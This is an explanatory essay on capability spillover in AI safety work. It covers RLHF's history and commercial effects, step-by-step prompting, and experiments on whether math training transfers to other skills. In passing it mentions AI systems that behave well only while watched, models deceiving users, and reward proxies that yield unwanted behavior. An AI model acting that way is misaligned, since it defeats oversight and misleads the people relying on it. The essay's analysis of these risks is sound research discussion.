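# Capability spillover as a limit on differential technological development

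## What are differential technological development and capability spillover?

Differential technological development is the strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they address. In his book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives encryption as an example. A fully developed quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects messages and bank transfers today, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are working to put quantum-resistant encryption in place before such a machine exists. This can succeed without anyone stopping work on quantum computing.

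Capability spillover is one reason differential technological development can fail. It occurs when work aimed at a protective capability also advances a dangerous one. Many authors call it a "capabilities externality", after the economists' term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, training an AI model to check software for errors may also make it better at other things, some of them dangerous.

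### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The term comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a philosopher's survey of the ways in which humanity could come to a permanent bad end. Bostrom doubted that bans would hold. If a technology has large commercial potential, he argued, a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance probably cannot prevent its development. For ozone-destroying chemicals a leaky ban may be good enough, but with a machine that copies itself in the wild a single breach could be fatal. (Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive of bans: the locks on a house will not stop a determined thief and are worth having all the same.)

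Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

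Bostrom also wrote that technologies that "advance offense and defense equally are neutral from a security perspective", unless a country "we identify as responsible" develops them, in which case they add to its lead over potential enemies. So for security purposes, a capability is worth speeding up only if it helps defense more than offense. A capability has defense dominance if, once both sides have it, defenders are better off against attackers than before. The definition assumes that both sides have the capability because almost any tool favors whoever gets it first.

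In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that funding decisions matter even if every feasible technology will eventually be built, because they can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, all of which matter. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on an online forum, reproduces the passage. Bostrom states the premise in a strong form, the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He also observes that researchers argue that a technology will be developed regardless of funding when their budgets face cuts, but almost never when they face increases, though the argument should apply equally to both.

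Sandberg gives a historical example of how the order in which technologies arrive can matter. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas. Both technologies arrive in either order, and the completion conjecture holds in both cases.

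Bostrom's idea circulated for two decades mostly among people who worried about catastrophic risks. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought it to researchers in innovation policy; Sandberg was one of the co-authors. The journal *Science and Public Policy* published the paper two years later under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories, for which Sandberg's chapter supplies most of the examples:

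- Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or have the potential to cause a catastrophe. Techniques for making dangerous pathogens more transmissible belong here.
- Safety technologies reduce the harm by modifying the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when an operator fits it to a coal-fired power plant.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it was. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
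- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk. Solar power can replace the coal plant altogether.

The second and third categories are hard to separate, since a seat belt, for example, is attached to the car, but the distinction matters little. The authors put more weight on two practical conditions: somebody must be able to anticipate what a technology will do, and somebody must be able to change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. Nielsen is less sure about anticipating effects, because he has heard some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive. Sandberg himself expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, which include AI, because their effects are unpredictable and often mixed.

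"Defensive acceleration", or def/acc, is a more recent, related idea. According to the essay *Beyond Defensive Technology*, it was first set out by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin emphasizes building defenses faster and has his own criteria for recognizing them.

### Spillover and dual use

The four categories describe what a technology does once it exists, while spillover concerns the work of building it. Spillover is easy to confuse with an older, more familiar problem.

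That older problem is dual use, where the same capability serves both protective and harmful ends. For example, a software company can use a model that finds security flaws to repair its own software, and an attacker can use the same model to break into that software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also records that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

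Suppose a company trains a model to prove theorems so that engineers can establish mathematically that a program is free of certain errors. An attacker would have little use for this model. Spillover occurs if the training, with its long chains of careful reasoning and its formal code, also makes the company's next model a better AI researcher. The danger then appears in a different field from the protective work, even if every user of the theorem prover is honest. Controlling who gets access, the usual remedy for dual use, does not prevent this because the company that did the training already has the gain.

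A single project can have both problems. A model trained to find security flaws could help attackers, and the training also teaches it to read unfamiliar code closely, which is a large part of an AI engineer's job. For any protective capability, we should therefore ask separately whether it helps defenders more than attackers in its own field and whether building it advances something dangerous in another. A theorem prover, for example, might clearly favor defenders while still advancing a dangerous capability elsewhere.

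Differential technological development works by changing the order in which technologies arrive, and spillover can undermine it by making the threat arrive sooner. Suppose a defense would arrive in ten years and the threat it counters in eight. Extra funding brings the defense forward to year six, two years ahead of the threat. If the same work also brings the threat forward to year five, the defense arrives a year after the threat, though still four years sooner than it would have without the funding.

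Only the part of the dangerous advance that the protective work caused should count against it. If competitors would have reached the dangerous capability just as soon without that work, the spillover does no additional harm. This is the futility argument again, and Bostrom's observation about research budgets applies to it. A developer who says that others would soon have produced the dangerous part has to consider whether they would soon have produced the protective part as well.

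### Why AI research ability is the neighbor people worry about

Protective work on AI could in principle advance many dangerous capabilities. Writers on the subject repeatedly single out AI research ability, which is an AI system's ability to help improve AI systems by generating ideas, writing code, running experiments and designing chips. Most dangerous capabilities are confined to one field, such as the ability to help someone design a pathogen. A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of every other capability, including pathogen design.

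The philosopher William MacAskill calls AI research and development "the most worrying capability" in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note that the research organization Forethought lists under January 2026. Once AI can do all of this work, he expects better systems to do better research and so produce still better systems sooner. Progress would be super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Developers could then move quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability and might be very hard to control. Many other new technologies would arrive in quick succession, leaving governments little time to respond to each. Power could also become concentrated, because a lead of a few months would mean a large, perhaps decisive, gap in capability.

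The loop does not require a single machine that improves itself. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, Eric Drexler described automating research and development as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, one that does not rely on autonomous, generally intelligent agents. Protective work might therefore contribute to the loop by supplying one research skill at a time, even if no one intends to build an AI researcher. By the time Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), AI systems were already helping researchers to write code, analyze papers and generate training data.

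One could reply that faster AI research would also speed up protection, and that by Bostrom's rule an advance that helps both sides equally is neutral. In 2002 Bostrom went further and listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, partly because it would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive devices and the defenses against them. Nielsen objects that this argument fails if superintelligence helps offense more than defense, and he suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development.

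The better answer seems to be the one in MacAskill's note, that human intellectual abilities would not speed up much along with everything else. Many defenses also take calendar time. People have to manufacture and inject vaccines, and administrators have to install software fixes on millions of computers. If the interval between warning and threat shrinks from ten years to one, a defense that takes two years to deploy will arrive too late, even if AI designed it in an afternoon. Speeding up research on threats and defenses equally can therefore favor the threats in practice.

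The strength of the argument depends on how much automation would speed up AI research. If progress is limited mainly by ideas and code, automating that work could produce something like the curve MacAskill describes, but the acceleration would be slower if the main limits are scarce chips and long experiments. In his note, MacAskill assumes the faster outcome without arguing for it at length. A milder acceleration would still matter to a strategy measured in years gained or lost, but accidentally improving AI's ability to do AI research would then be one drawback among several, not the overriding one. MacAskill wants rules to hold back this ability while helpful capabilities, such as forecasting and policy analysis, go ahead. His proposal assumes that developers can advance the helpful capabilities without also advancing the one he wants to restrict.

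### How developers train and test models

Whether one capability can be developed without another depends in part on how models acquire them. Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Learning consists of many repetitions of this process.

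In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text and code. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the actual continuation a higher probability. Developers don't target any particular skill at this stage, but predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, so the model picks up some of each.

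Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is answering, and less from increasing model size. Post-training is a promising place to try to steer AI toward protective skills, since developers choose the tasks.

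One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. A developer might collect ten thousand mathematics problems with full solutions, written by people or another model, and adjust the weights until the model tends to write similar solutions. The process is similar to pretraining but uses a small, carefully chosen set of text.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no written solutions, only problems and a program that checks answers. The model attempts each problem several times, say sixteen, and the program marks each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the problems have to be near the limit of what the model can already do. The method suits mathematics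 and programming, where software can check the answers, much better than, for instance, political judgment.

It is also only as good as the check. A program can pass every test its author thought of and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried. Proof checkers, such as Lean, largely remove this weakness. They are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The user or the model writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language.

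The same tool can be used for formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The weak point is the specification, because a program can meet an incomplete one and still be wrong. For example, if the specification requires only that a sorting program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it.

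Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually adjust the same set of weights. Training a model on proofs can therefore make it better or worse at writing code or planning experiments. When training on one kind of task changes performance on another, the change is called transfer.

Researchers use benchmarks to detect transfer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions, or faulty programs with tests that a correct repair must pass. Researchers can run it before and after a piece of training and compare the scores. However, if the training material resembles the benchmark, scores can rise further than ability does. The safety report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much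 of the complexity of real work. A ten-point gain on a set of AI engineering problems therefore does not mean that the model makes AI research ten percent faster.

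## By what routes does protective AI work advance dangerous capabilities?

A protective AI project leaves behind a trained model, a method, data and software, perhaps a product, and people who understand AI models better. Any of these can help someone build something dangerous, so spillover has at least five routes.

Protective training can improve a model's skill at related tasks through transfer, because it adjusts weights that those tasks share. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, saw this when they trained a language model at OpenAI to follow users' instructions. Most of the training data was in English, but the model also became more reliable at answering questions about computer code and following instructions in other languages. They showed this with a few examples and did not measure it, so the evidence is weaker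 than that from a controlled transfer experiment.

A method can spread further than a model because anyone who reads about it can apply it to a different goal. Suppose a safety team learns to train models from human judgments. The same technique will train a model toward whatever the judges reward, whether that is politeness or persuasiveness. The training algorithm needs only a score for each answer, so a developer can also replace the judges with an automated source of scores, such as a proof checker.

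Data, test environments and tools remain usable after the project that paid for them ends. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an online guide to research topics, notes that adding human feedback to the pretraining data can improve a model's later performance. Feedback that a company collected to make one model behave better can therefore make its next model more capable. Similarly, if a safety team builds a hundred automatically scored AI engineering problems to warn when models become good at AI research, a developer who wants such models can train on those problems.

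Protective work can advance capabilities by a commercial route, even if no technical knowledge is shared. The work makes a product safer or more useful, so more people pay for it, and the developer spends the revenue on chips and researchers for the next model. Competitors then raise their own spending. The usual example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

Better understanding of models also helps the people who build them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, might reveal that a model is deceiving its users or why it fails at a task. The designers of H3, a type of language model from 2022, used small memory tests inspired by interpretability research to help work out what earlier designs lacked. This route still looked weak soon after ChatGPT's release, when a safety researcher debating the matter could not name a leading model that owed a gain in accuracy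 to interpretability.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most arguments about spillover in AI center on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The technique began as alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. Within six years it was used to train ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever released.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, addresses the difficulty of specifying rewards for reinforcement learning. For example, it is not clear how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table, and an approximate formula often produces behavior that scores well but that nobody wanted. The paper connects this problem to the wider worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that people do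 not share. It also says that solving the problem could extend the reach of machine learning, so the researchers expected a gain in capability from the beginning.

Their method replaces the formula with a prediction of human judgment. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to assign a number to each moment of behavior so that the clips people choose get higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the reward model puts the probability that a person prefers the first clip at

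exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Meanwhile the original system learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn a high predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

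In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues on OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue text rather than do what a user asks. When the team asked it in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained the model to imitate them with supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each request. The team trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

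The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The extra training for the full-sized version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

These numbers can be read as good news for safety, since InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often on tasks such as summarizing a text. They also matter commercially, because a cheap alignment method improved responses to OpenAI's customers' requests more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. RLHF made more of the model's existing ability available to users without making the underlying model more knowledgeable. Scores on several standard benchmarks even fell at first, though the team recovered much of the loss by mixing some pretraining back in. People with bad intentions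 could also use the ability that RLHF made available. When the team asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues call the performance a model loses through alignment an "alignment tax", and warn that developers may not adopt a method with a high tax. This helps explain why spillover is so common in alignment research. Researchers who want companies to use their work have to look for alignment methods that reduce performance little and please customers, and those methods also help sell products.

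OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after training it in much the same way. UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and the bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF played a crucial part in the launch. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, while ChatGPT was polite enough to be acceptable to users, governments and the press. Its success then helped start a heavily funded race toward superintelligence.

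### How much did it speed up the field?

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended his role in developing RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that RLHF had so far added little to anyone's revenue and that other developers would have adopted it once it began to add more. He also expected safety researchers to contribute little to AI progress by accident, because they were few and were not trying to speed it up. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have.

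Christiano and the critic disagreed first about whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. Christiano believed that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He gave most of the credit to the chat format, easy access and several years of progress in the underlying models that the public had not noticed. He had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs and its successor trained with RLHF, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The InstructGPT experiments provide a better comparison, and their results support the critic. Contractors preferred the RLHF version to one with only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. However, this measures which single answers people prefer, not whether they would use or fund a product.

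The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. This is weak evidence, because the claim that Sydney was trained without RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter blamed poor training in general.

They also disagreed about redundancy, the share of the spillover that would have happened just as soon anyway. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done the same thing or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had pressed him to. The critic also argued that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up RLHF, and that it employed many of the same people. That leaves out DeepMind, which had helped develop RLHF and had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with it, in September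 2022. So OpenAI's researchers were probably replaceable, though the safety community as a whole may have been less so, because many of the likely replacements belonged to it.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it was going to happen anyway, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. But the harm also came sooner, so an early start is worthwhile only if safety researchers use the extra time for something that lasts. Christiano had hoped to build harder methods on top of RLHF, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He conceded that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, and that researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime.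 He called this the most convincing argument against the value of the early work.

The other half of Christiano's defense looks stronger. Companies are unlikely to adopt safety techniques that make their systems less useful, so a rule against every technique with commercial value would exclude most of the realistic ones and delay advanced AI only slightly. By the end of the exchange, both sides were estimating ChatGPT's effect on the arrival of advanced AI in weeks. A safety researcher who disagreed with Christiano elsewhere accepted that work should be judged by its balance of benefit and harm, but did not trust people to calculate it. Researchers' careers and salaries depend on making models better, so they will tend to conclude that their own work does more good than harm. On this view, they should follow a working rule of minimizing spillover, even if it sometimes forbids a good project.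 I find this persuasive as a reason for outside review, but less so as a reason not to have worked on RLHF.

### "Let's think step by step"

A much smaller invention raises the same question of cause and effect. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to questions for one of OpenAI's models. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set of school mathematics problems. The added sentence did not improve its performance on common-sense questions. A language model predicts each piece of its answer from the text so far, including what it has already written, so writing out the steps gives it intermediate results to work from.

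Safety researchers liked written reasoning because people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems by reading their reasoning, describes how the discovery of written reasoning strengthened hopes of understanding language models while also making them more capable. One could argue that this was spillover, because researchers published a trick that made models easier to read, the trick showed how much models gain from reasoning at length, and companies then built reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

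The causal claim is weak. Kojima and colleagues were trying to get better scores, and they present the prompt as a discovery about what models can do. Their result is a capability gain from capability research, so it is not spillover from safety work, even if it later helps with safety.

They were not the first, either. *Why We Think*, a survey of the field, lists work from 2021 in which models wrote intermediate steps on a "scratchpad". Other researchers had already shown that a few worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect, and with eight examples the arithmetic score rose further, to 93%. Virtual Uncle's blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did* traces the idea to people playing a text adventure game in July 2020, who made their characters explain each step aloud. The post is weak evidence for that date, but an idea that reached several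 groups within two years would have spread without any one of them.

Above all, a prompt does not change a model's weights. OpenAI (2024) says it used large-scale reinforcement learning, which does change them, to teach its o1 models to reason. The difference matters because, as the online essay *o1 is a bad idea* explains, this training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, including patterns that people can no longer follow, whereas the prompt draws out reasoning that a model can already produce in ordinary language. The prompt showed with little effort that better reasoning was possible, and it may have encouraged the people who then did the large-scale training.

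### Does alignment work always speed up AI?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch generalizes from cases like RLHF to argue that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten timelines, meaning the time left until very advanced AI arrives. A company that learns to make an AI system do what people want will use that knowledge almost at once, both to ship products and to build better tools for its own engineers. An obedient model can help write the code for an unsafe successor, and a truthful model can answer questions from the people building it. Critch does not conclude that researchers should stop. He thinks faster progress can sometimes make people safer, for instance by avoiding a sudden leap after years of chips piling up. He advises researchers to think hard about who will receive their results and what those people will do with them.

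Even if nearly all of this is true, the effect may be small, since "almost always" describes its direction but not its size. Better chips, programming frameworks and training algorithms also shorten timelines, probably by far more, and alignment is a small part of the work that makes AI valuable. Some alignment problems also have little to do with sales. A company can make money from a system that behaves well only while people are watching it, so research on that flaw may add little revenue, at least until the flaw causes an expensive accident. Critch's claim therefore fits work on obedience and reliability better than it fits alignment research as a whole.

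Nielsen's more radical objection is that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever or whatever uses it. It could help people find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would be as dangerous in this respect as a rebellious one. Alignment work reduces the risk of losing control, but it also makes superintelligence easier to develop and sell. Armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can also adapt the techniques to their own ends. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

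He also makes an economic argument that companies need their systems to behave acceptably, so they will pay for alignment work whatever any individual does. He concludes that people who care about safety should work on what the market does not supply, such as governance and defenses outside the AI companies.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with the rest. If the market would supply the alignment work anyway, one researcher's choice to do it or not has little effect on either the harm or the benefit. Nielsen's advice about where to work still holds, because extra effort does more on neglected problems. His much harsher belief is that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. That requires their work to have changed the timing, and he does not try to show by how much.

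Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised a different difficulty. If development ends in a "singleton", a single superintelligent system that dominates the world, then almost everything depends on whether that system is aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only one means to safety, and that it already attracts plenty of effort. He suspects that alignment work has made a singleton less likely while bringing it closer, but admits that the issue is very complicated. Byrnes's reply seems to me the best one available. It shows how much Nielsen's conclusion depends on a future in which many parties hold comparable systems, though it does not refute him.

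Nielsen acknowledges that his alternative also has a spillover problem. People working on governance and defensive technology increasingly use AI, and their subscriptions and expertise strengthen the companies he wants to be less powerful. He says he struggles with this in his own work and has no solution.

### Which routes can developers close?

Narrow design is most effective at limiting spillover through the trained model. A developer can train a separate model for a protective task, use it only for that task and keep its weights out of later products. Researchers can also narrow the goal, for example by training a model for honesty rather than for truthfulness as a whole. Truthfulness combines honest reporting with accurate beliefs, and more accurate beliefs make a model better at research of every kind. A model can learn to report its beliefs honestly without gaining any new knowledge.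 Honesty still has commercial value, since companies hesitate to sell a system that confidently states falsehoods, so a design that avoids teaching new skills may not reduce spillover through the commercial route at all.

Secrecy can keep methods, data and tools from outsiders, at least for a while. Conjecture, an AI safety company, planned to keep its models private by default and to decide case by case what research to publish. But other safety researchers cannot check or use work that is kept secret. Secrecy also helps little when an idea is as easy to rediscover as step-by-step prompting. And it does not prevent spillover inside a company that builds advanced AI, where the alignment team's results go straight to the colleagues training the next model.

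A company can avoid commercial spillover by keeping a product to itself. As Christiano pointed out, Anthropic had trained an assistant much like ChatGPT long before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for research without publicity. That was possible because the research did not need customers, but many protective tools do. For example, a program that finds security flaws protects only the software whose owners run it, so a developer who wants to protect many people has to make it popular.

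The understanding gained from protective work is the hardest kind of spillover to contain. To correct a dangerous tendency in a model, its developers have to know where the tendency comes from, and they will still have that knowledge when they train the next model.

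## Does training a model on mathematics improve its other skills?

Transfer is the easiest route of spillover to test, because researchers can train a model on one subject and measure how its scores change in others. Such experiments give stronger evidence than a correlation between models' scores in different subjects. Most of them use mathematics, which is close to the protective work of proving theorems and verifying software. Mathematics training often improves coding and science scores, sometimes by ten percentage points or more, but it can also leave them unchanged or lower them. Much of the improvement seems to come from the model making better use of skills it already had.

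### One model, two kinds of training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 14 billion weights and no post-training. Using about 47,000 mathematics problems, they trained some copies of the model by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and others by supervised fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated the solutions for fine-tuning, and the researchers threw out those with wrong answers.

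Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on long reasoning traces both made the model much better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, its score rose from 13.0% to 55.7% with reinforcement learning and to 52.0% with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also improved coding, raising the score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, from 29.7% to 40.6%, but fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. Both methods improved science performance by similar amounts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the score rose from 42.6% to 57.7% with reinforcement learning and to 55.9% with fine-tuning.

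Fine-tuning also damaged more ordinary abilities. The score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after fine-tuning, but was 70.0% after reinforcement learning. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produced, which takes only small adjustments to the weights, while fine-tuning pushes every word toward another model's way of writing. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model deliberated with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", a habit from its mathematics training.

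### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarize such results in a single number. For each test they compute the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. They then average these gains within each group of tests and define

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 100 means scores in other areas grew by the same proportion as scores in mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning had an index of +79.6 on four tests of "other reasoning": LiveCodeBench, GPQA, HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists) and ACPBench (questions about planning).

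Nearly all of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. The other gains were 37% on LiveCodeBench, 35% on GPQA and 7% on HeadQA. The four gains average 148%, compared with 176% in mathematics, which gives an index of 84, close to the published figure. Without ACPBench, the average gain falls to 26% and the index to about 15.

The starting score of 10.7% is suspicious because random guessing would normally do better on a multiple-choice test. The scoring program probably could not read many of the untrained model's answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same starting model and almost the same problems, and measured the untrained model at 54.3% on ACPBench. The table gives both experiments' scores in percent; "RL" is reinforcement learning and "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning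 on long reasoning traces.

| Test | 2025: before | RL | SFT | 2026: before | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
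| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

In the repeat, reinforcement learning on mathematics again improved coding, and fine-tuning again hurt it. The gains from reinforcement learning were about half as large in coding and a third as large in science, but the model had also learned less mathematics. Relative to the gain in mathematics, the results of the two experiments are similar. The 2026 scores give an index of 18 to 20, depending on which mathematics tests are included, and 15 or 16 without the planning test.

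Even so, the index of 15 is a poor summary, because it compares relative gains. Competition scores that start near 13% can quadruple, which makes gains in other skills look small. In percentage points, the 2025 gain in coding was about two-fifths of the gain on MATH500, which is a lot of transfer. The index is also unreliable when mathematics barely improves, because it divides by that improvement. One copy, fine-tuned on solutions without extended reasoning, had an index of +741.5 although its coding score had fallen. Scores on individual tests are a safer guide than either the index or the averages. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the four tests of other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores average 51.0.

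Huan and colleagues also computed the index for models that other groups had released, and concluded that reinforcement learning transfers better than fine-tuning. Their own experiment provides good evidence for this, but there is little evidence from larger models. The only model with 32 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 15.8 on other reasoning tasks, while three fine-tuned models of the same size had indices between 13 and 17.

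### When other skills stand still or get worse

Google's Gemma-3-12B gained almost nothing outside mathematics in most of Cheng and colleagues' tests. After the same reinforcement learning, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 30.5% to 30.8% and its GPQA score fell slightly. But its MATH500 score rose by only two points, so there was little improvement to transfer. Unlike the Qwen model, it had already been through post-training.

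Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, report a far worse result for coding. They used reinforcement learning on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged its scores on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. In one run, the mathematics training consisted of CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. This training cut the average from 67.46% to 29.59%. Training on ordinary competition problems cut it only to 60.60%.

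Even this smaller drop may not mean that the model became worse at programming. Its HumanEval score rose from 70% to 82% while its MBPP score fell from 65% to 39%, which is odd because the two tests measure much the same skill. The researchers ran MBPP with three worked examples in the prompt and HumanEval with none, and they found elsewhere in the study that a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and testing can badly lower scores. An instruction-trained version of the same model lost only about two points after training on CountDown. So training on a narrow task can sharply lower a model's score on another task, but the experiment is weak evidence that mathematics and programming conflict.

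*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) gives a better reason for doubt. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion weights, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each run three times. Performance improved on other mathematics tests but barely changed on HumanEval or on a set of science questions. Larger models got worse at "who lives in which house" logic puzzles, most clearly those with 14 billion weights.

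The tests were too small to detect modest transfer. They included the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval and 200 questions each for science and logic, so a change of three or four points could easily be due to chance. HumanEval is also fairly easy, so the best models had little room to improve. Still, a gain in science as large as the one in the 2025 Qwen3 experiment should have been visible.

The length of the models' reasoning may explain part of the difference. Tan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), while both Qwen3-14B experiments allowed about 16,000. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that length mattered in fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B on short worked solutions, which raised its score on school mathematics from 40.7% to 72.4% but lowered its scores on GPQA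 and a logical reasoning test by about two points each.

They also tested a 32-billion-weight model that another group had fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems, whose long solutions included checks along the way. Its scores rose by 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on the logic test, relative to its scores before fine-tuning. Its answers in other subjects also became much longer. The two models differ in size and in much else, so the comparison between them is not clean. Long solutions don't guarantee transfer either, since Qwen3-14B's coding score fell. But 817 mathematics problems cannot have taught a model much physics or chemistry, so the training must have changed how it used what it had already learned.

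### New skills, or better use of old ones?

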